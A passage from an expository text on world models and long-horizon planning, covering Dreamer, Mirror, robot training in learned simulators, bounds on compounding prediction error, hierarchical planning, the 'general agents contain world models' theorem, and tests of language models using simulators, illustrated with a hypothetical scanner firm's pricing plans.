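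Dreamer looks several steps ahead and combines the results in a lambda-return. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it in this form:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ [ (1 − λ) vₜ₊₁ + λ Rₜ₊₁ ]

Here *r* is the predicted reward, *v* is the value function's estimate, γ is the discount, and λ sets how much weight goes to the rest of the rollout rather than to the next estimate. At the last step of the rollout, *R* equals *v*. Dreamer 3 sets λ to 0.95.

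Suppose the scanner firm simulates two quarters of the price plan, with losses of 2 million and then 1 million. The value function estimates the firm's prospects at 6 million after one quarter and 10 million after two. Without discounting, the return from the second quarter onwards is −1 + 10 = 9 million. The return from the start is −2 + 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 9 = 6.85 million, so training moves the starting estimate towards that figure.

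A chain of such short predictions can account for a distant result. For example, an agent might be 300 steps away from a single reward of 1. Rollouts that begin within 15 steps of the reward can reach it, so the value function learns to rate those states at 0.96 or more. Rollouts that begin up to 15 steps earlier can end in one of those states and use its value in their own estimates. After about 20 rounds, the estimated value of a state 300 steps from the reward is about 0.41, although no rollout was longer than 15 steps. But the chain has to start at a reward that the model can predict, and if the value function overrates one state, it will come to overrate the states that lead there.

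Dreamer 3 learned to find diamonds from scratch, with about 1,400 hours of play in the real game and no human examples. It earned one point for each of 12 milestones, such as the first log or the first stone pickaxe, and had to work out for itself how to reach them. All ten agents found at least one diamond, but by the end of training they found one in only 0.4% of episodes. The experiment also made breaking blocks and crafting easier than in the normal game. Simulated practice helped the system learn more from each hour of real play, but it still learned from its own successes and failures.

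### The three phases of Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4, presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), is the closest test of whether simulated practice can replace real practice. It had to find diamonds in Minecraft, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without playing the real game during training. It learned from 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI had paid people to record, except for a tenth that the developers set aside for testing.

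In the first phase, a world model with 2 billion parameters learned to predict the recorded video from earlier frames and the player's actions. To test the model, a person attempted 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model. But Dreamer 4's model predicts from only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

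The model learned most of what it knew from video alone. In a separate test, Hafner and colleagues gave it the players' actions for only 100 hours of the video. By one measure, its accuracy improved 85% as much as it did with the actions for all of the video. A firm might similarly learn a lot about a market from public events without knowing every decision behind them.

In the second phase, the system learned to predict rewards for 20 tasks and to imitate the players, a method called behaviour cloning. The recordings came with a log of events, so the developers could mark when a player did something like mine iron ore or craft a pickaxe. The system imitated only stretches of play in which the player completed one of the tasks.

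In the third phase, the policy trained inside the world model, starting each rollout from a recorded moment. Training made each action more likely if its lambda-return exceeded the value function's estimate, and less likely if it fell short. A penalty kept the policy close to the one that had imitated the players, which probably also kept it in situations that the world model could predict well.

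### How far each agent got

Hafner and colleagues then tested the agents in 1,000 episodes of the real game, each up to an hour long. Each episode began in a new world with an empty inventory. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item.

| Item | VPT | Cloning from scratch | Cloning from Gemma 3 | Cloning from the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
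| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
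| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | none | none | none | none | 0.7 |

OpenAI trained the VPT agent to imitate people in online videos, after using a smaller set of recordings to infer which keys those people had pressed. This version learned from 270,000 hours of video, about 100 times as much as Dreamer 4. A later version found diamonds, but only after roughly 200,000 hours of practice in the real game. The comparison in the table favors Dreamer 4, because it received a prompt for each subtask while VPT played without instructions. A cloned agent without prompts is a fairer match for VPT, and it made a stone pickaxe in 8.8% of episodes, while VPT never made one.

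The last two columns show what simulated practice added. It made no real difference to the early items, which the cloned policy already obtained almost every time. It raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to get one from 17 minutes to about 13. Only the agent that practised in the simulation found diamonds. It did so in seven of 1,000 episodes, so its true success rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 1.4%.

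Learning to predict video helped agents obtain an iron pickaxe more than practice did. Cloning from scratch succeeded in 0.6% of episodes, while cloning that started from the world model succeeded in 16.9%. An agent built on Gemma 3, which was trained on far more text and images, succeeded in 11.2%. This is good evidence for LeCun's view that a system can learn a great deal by watching before it acts.

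### Who planned the 20,000 steps?

Dreamer 4 uses a discount of 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of

1 / (1 − 0.997) ≈ 333 steps,

or about 17 seconds of play. A reward 333 steps away still counts for 37% of its full value. At 20,000 steps the figure is 0.997²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁷, which is far too small to guide the agent's first move.

The experimenters supplied the order of subtasks. During each test, the agent followed a fixed list of 24 subtasks that led up to a final instruction to mine diamonds. The list began with ten logs and 20 planks, then a crafting table, sticks and a wooden pickaxe. It included making a furnace and then iron ingots, but not placing the furnace or finding fuel, which the agent had to work out itself. Still, the agent never had to discover that mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, or that getting an iron pickaxe requires a stone one.

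The policy cloned from the world model made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes with prompts and 0.1% without them. Hafner and colleagues did not include an agent that practised in the simulation but played without prompts in their comparison, so it is unclear how much of the order of steps it could have learned from practice.

The search for the diamond is the longest part of the task that prompts don't break into smaller steps. In successful episodes, the agent got its iron pickaxe after about 13 minutes on average and its diamond after about 21, though the first average covers many more episodes. The difference suggests that the last stage takes roughly 9,000 steps, or 27 times the effective horizon. The agent also did worst at this stage, finding a diamond in only about one in 40 of the episodes in which it made an iron pickaxe. Diamonds are rare, so a longer horizon might not have helped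 much. But the result is consistent with Dreamer 4 having learned a series of short skills, with little foresight beyond them.

For the scanner firm, the list of subtasks is most of the strategy. The firm could cut prices, train hospital staff on its machines, and then raise prices, or it could hold prices, develop the new scanner, and launch it in year four. A system like Dreamer 4 might learn to carry out either list well, but the firm wants to know which to choose. In Minecraft, the rules largely settle the order of the subtasks. Hafner and colleagues say that discovering such intermediate goals automatically is a task for future research.

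### Outcomes hidden in the recordings

During simulated practice, Dreamer 4 received predicted feedback on how each subtask turned out. It received no feedback on the outcomes of its own actions in the real game, and it did not need a training signal from a complete 20,000-step game, real or simulated.

But the recordings contained many real outcomes. *Contractor Demonstrations*, OpenAI's notes on the data, describes a batch in which players had 20 minutes to craft a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds. Many must have failed, since players with this task and time limit collected diamonds in 15% of episodes. That is still about 20 times Dreamer 4's rate, in a third of the time. The players had already done the trial and error, and the event log marked where they had succeeded.

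Dreamer 4 shows that a system can learn from other people's outcomes and then improve by practicing in simulation, without trying anything in the real world. This is useful wherever trial and error is dangerous or slow. The result suggests that the need for ground truth moves to another part of the system, and it doesn't show that a system can do without long-run outcomes altogether.

The recordings could hold about 7,600 games of 20 minutes each. A firm that wanted equally rich data would need records of thousands of five-year plans, showing every decision each firm made, the situation it faced at the time, and the date it reached each intermediate goal. Business histories contain some of this but leave out most of the decisions.

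### A successor that skips the practice

Mirror, the system in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found diamonds far more often than Dreamer 4 and used no imagination training. Mirror splits the work between two models. A video planner generates the next few frames that an expert player would see, and a second model predicts which key presses and mouse movements would produce them. The planner then receives the frames that actually resulted and plans again.

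When the second model had learned from recordings of human play, Mirror found a diamond in seven of 128 episodes (5.5%). That is nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate, but the exact ratio is uncertain with so few successes. Mirror's planner was also seven times as large as Dreamer 4 and had learned from general video before training on Minecraft. The comparison suggests that better knowledge of what successful people do can help more than simulated practice, though it doesn't prove that such practice is useless.

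Ryu and colleagues also tried training without recorded actions. The second model started from scratch and learned, without rewards, by trying to follow the video plans in the real game. After 140 hours of play, it made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of episodes, compared with 1.7% for Dreamer 3 after the same amount of play. The second model never found a diamond. It also still relied on human knowledge, because the planner supplied an expert's idea of what to do next.

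Mirror did not solve the problem of long plans either. Its planner could handle some tasks of three to five minutes by itself, but for the hour-long diamond task it needed a hand-written program that checked the player's inventory and chose the next subgoal. Ryu and colleagues expect language models to take over this job. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports a win by language-model agents that wrote programs to control their players. But those agents worked in the live game, where they could see what each program did.

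### From simulated practice to real robots

The strongest evidence that simulated practice carries over to the physical world comes from robots. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started with a policy that imitated human demonstrations and trained it further inside a video world model. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, judged from the generated video whether each attempt had succeeded. The researchers then tested the policy on real robot arms, with 50 attempts at each task, and compared it with the original policy and with one trained in a conventional simulator with hand-programmed physics.

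| Task | Imitation only | Conventional simulator | Learned world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The gains on the eggplant tasks are especially impressive because the policy trained in the world model had not practised these exact tasks there, while the policy trained in the conventional simulator had practised copies of them. Simulated practice can teach skills that work in reality, but each imagined attempt lasted at most 40 steps, and nothing in the scene reacted strategically to the robot.

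The robot experiment also depended on GPT-4o's verdicts. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) separates errors in predicting what will happen from errors in scoring it. It proves that random scoring errors average out over many rollouts, but a consistent bias does not. If a judge always accepts an eggplant that lands beside the sink, more practice will only reinforce that mistake. With a discount of 0.997, a scoring error of 0.01 at every step can change the estimated total by up to 3.3, which is more than the reward for completing three of Dreamer 4's subtasks. A simulated market whose scoring slightly overvalues market share could mislead the scanner firm in the same way, however many plans the firm simulates.

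Real data can also correct the world model. *GroundedDream* (2026) trained a world model on 80 recordings of a two-armed robot and adjusted it to match real physics more closely. Practice in the adjusted model raised the robot's average success rate by 20 percentage points over imitation alone, compared with 8 points for practice in the unadjusted model.

One round of correction may not be enough, because practice changes what the policy does. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only the changed policy reaches. It describes a robot system that deals with this by running the new policy, recording the results and training the world model on them before the next round of practice. A robot can make such recordings in minutes, but if the scanner firm's policy learned in simulation to start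 a price war, the firm would have to start a real one to record the results.

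## How model errors grow over a long plan

A firm that won't start a price war just to check its simulation has to plan with whatever errors the simulation contains. It needs to know how large those errors could be by year five, because a model that predicts next week almost perfectly can still be badly wrong about the result of a plan that takes hundreds of weeks.

### From one step to many

Total variation measures a model's error as the largest gap between the probability the model gives any event and the true probability. If the model gives a rival a 30% chance of matching a price cut, the true chance is 32%, and the gap is no larger for any other event, the total variation is 0.02.

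Suppose that the model is off by at most *e* at every step, whatever the situation and whatever the firm does. Let *dₜ* be the total variation between the predicted and the true distribution of states after *t* steps. Both start from the same known state, so *d₀* is 0. Passing two distributions through the same step never moves them further apart, so the old gap cannot widen by itself, and the model's new mistake adds at most *e*:

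dₜ₊₁ ≤ dₜ + e, and therefore dₜ ≤ te

If a plan earns a reward between 0 and 1 at the end of *H* steps and nothing before, the model misjudges the expected reward by at most *He*. If the plan earns such a reward at every step, starting in the known state, the possible errors add up to

e(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = eH(H − 1)/2

If *e* = 0.001, which would be excellent for a model of a market, the model misjudges an end reward by at most 0.1 over 100 steps, so a plan with a predicted 70% chance of success has a true chance between 60% and 80%. Over 1,000 steps the bound is 1, which is uninformative because the reward always lies between 0 and 1. With rewards at every step, the predicted total could be off by about 5 out of a possible 100 over 100 steps, and by about 500 out of a possible 1,000 over 1,000 steps.

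Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the simple sum is too pessimistic for long plans, because it lets the model misplace more than all of the probability there is. They tracked the overlap instead, meaning the probability that the two distributions share. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − *e* of it, so

dₜ ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ

With *e* = 0.001, this gives 0.095 after 100 steps and 0.63 after 1,000. The longer forecast is therefore still slightly useful, but the true chance of success could be 7% when the model predicts 70%.

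Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches this bound, so nobody can improve on it without further assumptions. In their example, one state pays a reward forever, and the model wrongly predicts a small chance at each step of dropping into a state that never pays. The scanner firm should worry more about a model that omits a real risk. If its model leaves out a 0.1% weekly risk of losing its safety licence, the predictions for any single week are nearly perfect, but over five years they miss a 23% chance of ruin.

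These are worst cases. A model that overestimates orders in one quarter may underestimate them in the next, and many of its mistakes won't affect the result. Some systems also shrink earlier errors over time. If a model adds an error of 0.1% at each step and the system shrinks any existing error by 10% per step, the total error never exceeds 1%. If the system instead enlarges existing errors by 10% per step, the total passes 100% within 50 steps. Vilimelis Aceituno found the same contrast between systems that repeat a cycle and chaotic ones.

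The firm also uses the model to choose between plans, which can double the loss. Over 100 steps, the model's estimate might be 0.1 too low for the best plan and 0.1 too high for a worse one, so the firm could pick a plan 0.2 worse than the best.

### Why search favours overrated plans

Suppose the firm compares plans that are all equally good, and the model's estimates of their profits have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 million. The model's estimate for each plan is right on average, but the firm picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is probably too high. With 10 plans, the highest estimate is too high by an average of about 1.5 standard deviations, or 15 million. With 1,000 plans, the average overestimate grows to about 3.2 standard deviations, or 32 million.

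Searching more can still be worthwhile if the plans really differ. Suppose their true values also vary with a standard deviation of 10 million. The best-looking of 10 plans is then truly about 11 million better than average, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 23 million better. In both cases, the model's estimate of the gain is twice the true gain. A firm that knows this can halve the estimated gain and still choose the same plan.

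An error that affects all plans equally, such as an overly high forecast of hospital budgets, doesn't change their ranking. Errors that are larger for some plans than for others are dangerous, and models are usually least accurate about unfamiliar actions, as He and colleagues found with MuZero. A wide search then tends to pick the plans whose results the model predicts least accurately. The bounds above don't protect the firm from this, because they require an error of at most *e* in every situation, while developers usually measure the average error on situations like those in the training data.

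Many planners repeatedly adjust a plan, each time calculating which small change would bring its predicted result closer to the goal, rather than only sampling plans and keeping the best. *GRASP*, by Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, explains why this can fail in models that learn from images. The states in the training data fill only a thin slice of the states the model can represent. Just outside that slice, a tiny change in the state can cause a large change in the prediction, because no training example constrained the predictions there. A planner that keeps making changes to improve the prediction can therefore find a state from which the model wrongly predicts that it has reached the goal. Image classifiers have the same weakness, so a change too small for people to notice can make them mislabel a picture.

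### A better predictor that planned worse

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) reports a case where building a model with smaller errors did not help. Singh, an independent researcher, tried to reproduce the results of LeWorldModel, a system that predicts a compressed version of the next video frame and plans with those predictions. The task was TwoRoom, in which a dot has to reach a target in an arena of two rooms joined by a door.

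Singh compared the model that LeWorldModel's developers released with two of his own. By mistake, his early model received only one in five of the actions it was supposed to learn from. His later model did not have this problem. In the table, a one-step error of 1 would be as bad as predicting that nothing moves. Near goals were 25 video frames away in a recorded run, and far goals were 100 frames away. Each success rate comes from 50 attempts.

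| Model | One-step error | Near goals, 50 steps | Far goals, 50 steps | Far goals, 150 steps | Average final distance from far goals, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early model | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% | 40.5 |
| Released model | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% | 122.5 |
| Singh's corrected model | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% | 116.6 |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% | 111.1 |

More accurate models planned better for near goals, but for far goals, the model with seven times the prediction error of the most accurate one planned best by a wide margin. After 50 steps, the two more accurate models ended up further from the goal on average than random actions, although they reached it more often. They mostly overshot, and giving them three times as many steps barely helped.

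Singh suggests that an accurate model may make the planner choose the largest possible movements, while a vaguer one leads it to move more cautiously. He did not test this. He also points out that the two models that overshot used the last three frames to make predictions, while the early model used only one, which could explain the difference just as well.

The planner simulated 25 steps at a time, carried them all out and then planned again, so it never simulated the whole path to a distant goal. This result therefore suggests that a planner can fail even with a good model when the goal lies beyond the end of its simulation, but it is poor evidence of how errors build up over 100 steps.

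The experiment covers one toy task, and Singh trained each of his models only once. Elsewhere in the study, a planned test found a 39-point difference between two kinds of goal, but the difference disappeared when he repeated the test with another model. The reversal in the table could disappear too. But it refutes the assumption that the model that best predicts one step ahead must also be the best for planning. A firm would be relying on that assumption if it chose between market models by how well they forecast next quarter's orders.

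### Fewer, longer steps

A model can make fewer predictions if each one covers more time. Over 1,000 steps with an error of 0.001 each, the simple bound on an end reward is 1. A model that covers the same period in 20 steps could make errors ten times as large, 0.01 per step, and the bound would still be only

20 × 0.01 = 0.2

The longer step is better by this measure as long as its error grows by a smaller factor than its length. Here each step is 50 times as long, so the two models would be equally good if the longer step had an error of 0.05.

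*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with two world models that work on different timescales. One planner uses the coarse model, which predicts the result of a sequence of movements, to find a rough route to the goal. The first predicted stop on that route becomes the target for a second planner, which uses the fine model to work out the individual movements. Both planners plan again as new images come in. The models learn only to predict, without rewards.

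The table compares this method with planning on the fine model alone. In Push-T, the system has to push a T-shaped block into a given position.

| Task | Fine model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, 50 steps | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T, 75 steps | 17% | 61% |
| New mazes, medium distance | 84% | 95% |
| New mazes, long distance | 44% | 83% |
| Real robot arm, move a cup | 0% | 70% |
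| Real robot arm, move a box | 0% | 60% |
| Real robot arm, open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |

The coarse model's advantage over the fine model grew with distance, as expected if errors build up with every step. Using a larger fine model did not eliminate this advantage. But the coarse model also leaves the planner far fewer combinations to search, so the advantage can't be due only to smaller errors.

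The robot results have another cause. The fine model in those tests was V-JEPA 2, which had moved objects successfully in earlier work when people supplied intermediate goals. It failed every time with the cup and the box when given only a picture of the final scene. To move a cup, the arm first has to go and pick it up, which makes the scene look less like the final picture, so a planner built only to increase the resemblance gets stuck. The scanner firm's price plan also has to move away from its goal first, since the firm loses money for two years before it gains anything.

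*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer steps. In its simulation, a robot arm rearranges six blocks, and the world model makes one prediction for each complete skill, such as stacking one block on another. A skill takes 256 control steps. A planner using short movements solved 1% of single-skill tasks and none of the longer ones. The best version using whole skills solved 93% to 96% of tasks that needed up to six skills in a row.

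Its success rate began to fall when tasks needed seven skills, and by then the main problem had shifted from the model to the search. On a task that needed 14 skills, the model correctly scored an ideal plan as ending far closer to the goal than random plans. The search didn't find such plans because it kept the partial plans that seemed nearest to the goal and threw out those that began with necessary detours. Keeping eight times as many partial plans made no difference.

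The best version relied on people to label each demonstrated skill and write rules for when a skill was possible, for example that the robot can't move a block with another on top of it. Without those rules, the success rate dropped by 10 to 47 percentage points. A version that learned its own set of skills did as well on single-skill tasks, but its success rate was only half to three quarters as high on tasks of two to five skills.

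For the scanner firm, a quarterly model would cover five years in 20 steps, while a daily model would need about 1,250 working days. But the firm's records contain about 60 times as many days as quarters, so the quarterly model would have far fewer examples to learn from, and its error per step may well grow faster than the length of the step. Martin and colleagues could train weather models on long steps only because they had 10,000 years of simulated climate. The firm would also need to know which large steps are worth modelling. For example, "train hospital staff on our machines" is a useful step only to someone who already suspects that trained staff will keep a hospital from switching.

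Demonstrations can supply the intermediate steps instead. In *FF-JEPA*, Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026) trained one model to predict how actions change a scene and another to predict where an expert would be a short time later. The second model learned from recordings that did not include the expert's actions. It proposes a nearby target, and the planner uses the first model to search for a way to reach it. On long tasks this worked better than planning towards a picture of the goal, even when that planning used a hierarchy of models. The method resembles the Mirror system in Minecraft, and in both the long-range knowledge came from people or programs that had already completed the task.

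### Planners that are harder to fool

A planner can also avoid relying on simulations that are likely to be unreliable. A common method is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points and lower the score of any plan for which their predictions differ. Suppose five models predict a profit of between 38 and 42 million from the product plan, and between 10 and 90 million from the price plan, with an average of 50. A planner that compares only the averages picks the price plan, but one that subtracts a penalty for the spread in predictions will probably pick the product plan.

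This guards against the lucky errors that search tends to select, because all five models rarely make the same one for a given plan. It doesn't guard against a gap in the data that all five share, such as a lack of years in which a rival answered a price cut. The penalty also makes the firm less likely to try anything new, since the models disagree most about plans that nobody has tried. Masip and colleagues use a simpler safeguard with a similar drawback, which is to start the planner's search with actions typical of the training data.

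GRASP, developed by Psenka and colleagues, targets the false goals that a planner finds by following the slope of the model's predictions. An ordinary planner of this type repeatedly changes the actions and simulates the whole plan from the start. GRASP treats the intermediate states as guesses and improves them all at once, along with the actions. It penalises any guess that doesn't match what the model predicts from the previous one. It adds random noise to the guesses to keep the search from settling too early, and occasionally simulates the whole plan to keep the guesses realistic.

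GRASP's crucial change is to follow the slope of the model's predictions with respect to the actions but ignore the slope with respect to the states. A robot has only a few controls, so the training data cover the possible actions densely, but they cover only a tiny part of the possible states. Ignoring the slope with respect to the states therefore removes the planner's easiest way to exploit the model's errors.

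In Push-T, GRASP succeeded in 59% of attempts at 40 steps, about as often as a method that samples plans at random and refines the best (61%), and took a quarter of the time. At 60 steps, GRASP succeeded in 26% of attempts and the sampling method in 7%. At 80 steps, the rates were 10% and 3%. GRASP did better on the longer plans, but its success rate still fell by more than four fifths when the horizon doubled from 40 to 80 steps.

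The third remedy, which the game-playing systems and Dreamer also rely on, is to stop the simulation early and let a value function judge the state it has reached. Matoses Gimenez and colleagues mention TD-MPC2, a robot control system that plans this way. If the value function is wrong by at most *v*, the error in an end reward after *h* simulated steps is at most

he + v

With 20 steps and *e* = 0.001, the model adds at most 0.02 to the error. If *v* is 0.3, nearly all the possible error comes from the value function, and a perfect model would hardly improve the plan. Short simulations keep errors from accumulating in the world model, but the scanner firm still needs evidence about year five to correct the value function.

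None of these methods has eliminated the problem. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), still lists compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent challenges.

### What long-range skill requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, any agent that is good enough at a wide range of long goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, however it acquired its skill. Under those conditions, a developer cannot avoid the need for an accurate world model by training a policy directly.

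The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the state fully, the transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. Given the same goal and history, the agent always takes the same action. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent.

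Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's choices alone, one can then calculate an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on all goals of up to 101 subgoals. For an event with a true probability of 0.5, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would require the same relative success rate on goals of up to about 10,000 subgoals.

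The proof works by offering the agent bets. In one hypothetical bet, the scanner firm cuts its prices 100 times under identical conditions, and the agent chooses between two goals. The first is to take action A and then have the largest rival match at most 60 of the cuts. The second is to take action B and then have the rival match more than 60. A competent agent starts with the action tied to the more likely outcome. By varying the number 60 and noting where the agent switches from B to A, an observer can work out what probability of a matching cut the agent's choices imply.

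An agent that optimizes only for the next step doesn't need to know how likely each action is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about those probabilities. It only has to know which action is most likely to work, and that action might work 90% of the time or 9%. Over many steps the size of the probability matters, because the agent has to weigh a long safe route against a short risky one.

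A further test of the method used agents in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. The models recovered from their choices were still fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can see only in part. An agent therefore can't avoid learning about its environment by randomising. The paper also showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer kinds of goal than the original result assumed.

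Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, questioned the requirement that an agent be competent at everything. They proved that if an agent acts only on the current state and is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 100% there is some long enough goal on which it fails more often. Real agents are good at some things and bad at others, and they can succeed even if their model is completely wrong about things that don't matter to their task. The scanner firm's agent, for example, may need an accurate model of its largest rival but not of the weather.

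Lu and colleagues therefore proved a local version, in which an agent that performs well on goals that depend on one particular transition has an accurate implied probability for that transition. But their procedure for certifying this compares the agent's probability with the true one, which must be known beforehand. A developer can supply the true probability in a simulator, but the firm would already have to know how likely its rival is to start a price war.

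The theorem undermines the idea that a system could become good at long plans in general through clever habits, without an accurate world model. An agent could get that model from outcome feedback, from watching others or from reading, and the proof doesn't favour any of these sources. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, only that its choices contain the information in the model.

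Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can be reliably good at a wide range of long goals where the world is too complex, or the data too scarce, for anyone to learn an accurate model. Barak and Edelman would probably welcome this conclusion. An agent in such a world would have to keep learning as it acts, and it could learn only as fast as the world responds. Markets break two of the theorem's assumptions, since rivals change their behaviour and a bankrupt firm can't return to where it started. Richens and colleagues expect the limits to be even tighter in more realistic environments.

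## Whether language models can plan by reasoning and simulation

A system can contain an accurate world model without using it to plan. For example, a language model may have learned from books how price wars tend to go, and still recommend a price cut to the scanner firm without first predicting how the firm's rivals would respond.

Language models look ahead in three main ways. Some reason in text alone, writing out what each action would lead to. Some call a separate simulator to predict the result of an action they are considering. Others write a program that models the situation, and a search algorithm then runs the program to look for a plan.

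### Reasoning in text

In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning in text with a crafting game. An agent starts with some materials and must combine them step by step into a target item. The recipes are largely made up, and the researchers trained their models from scratch, so the models had learned only from the study's training data.

The agent in effect searches backwards from the goal in the text it writes. Suppose it has to make a Star Elixir. It writes down the goal and recalls a recipe. If the recipe calls for a Quartz Solution and the agent has none, the agent recalls that making one takes one item from the Crystalgrain category and one from the Glowfern category. It finds a Crystal Speck and a Glow Frond in its inventory, recognizes that they fit those categories, and combines them. Then it starts again with the new inventory.

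A model that wrote out this reasoning succeeded in 98.9% of attempts at tasks of one to five steps, compared with 89.5% for a model that named each action directly. The difference grew to 39 percentage points at six to eight steps and 46 points at nine or more. Direct answering took less text and improved faster early in training, but it levelled off much lower. That makes sense, because a model that answers directly must get every intermediate step right at once, without writing any down.

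Both models learned by imitating good solutions. When Men and colleagues mixed four good styles of solution with eight that included poor decisions, success on the longer tasks fell almost to zero. The records of real firms also contain many poor decisions that nobody has labeled.

### Calling a simulator

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine vision-language models access to a simulator in four interactive tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, walking to a target in a realistic 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. The simulator was a copy of the task, so its predictions were exactly right.

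At each turn, the model sees the current picture and a record of what has happened so far. It chooses an action and whether to carry it out or only simulate it. In Sokoban, it might simulate pushing a box to the left. If the simulator returns a picture of the box stuck in a corner, the model can choose a different push, because the real box hasn't moved.

The table gives averages over the four tasks. The second column is the share of attempts in which the model called the simulator at least once.

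| Model | Used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

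Six of the nine models did worse with a perfect simulator than without one, and only the two GPT-5 models did better. GPT-5 gained the most on the frozen lake, where its success rate rose from 77% to 89%, and in Sokoban, where it rose from 6% to 14%.

The world model made no errors, so wrong predictions can't explain these losses. The models misused about 15% of the predictions they received. When Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the failures by cause, it often attributed them to models repeating the same actions or planning again and again without progress. Models that called the simulator more often on a task were less likely to succeed, though harder tasks probably also prompt more calls. Instructing the models to simulate before every action made the results even worse.

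The rules of the test may explain part of the loss. In the procedure Qian and colleagues describe, a simulated action uses up one of the agent's limited turns, just as a real one does. Llama-4-Maverick simulated in almost every attempt and lost the most, and it may sometimes have run out of turns.

Only on questions about pictures did some models use simulation in fewer than 1% of cases, and the simulator there was a video generator that made mistakes. GPT-5 never called it and answered 68% of the questions correctly whether or not it had access. Ignoring an unreliable simulator can be sensible, so the low rate is weaker evidence of a problem than the losses in the interactive tasks.

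Qian and colleagues also noticed that models tend to simulate only one guess, to confirm it, and that a plausible picture can then make a wrong guess more convincing. They recommend simulating several possibilities and comparing them. A scanner firm that already favours the price plan could make the same mistake by simulating only that plan and stopping when the result looks good.

### Training a model to use foresight

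Training can make simulation much more useful. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a simulator, itself a language model trained to predict the next situation in text-based tasks. One set of tasks, ALFWorld, takes place in a simulated household, where an agent might have to heat food or put two objects in a drawer.

Before each action, the agent decides how many steps to imagine, which can be zero. For each step, it proposes an action and reads the simulator's prediction. It then considers whether the imagined steps make progress or run into trouble before choosing a real action.

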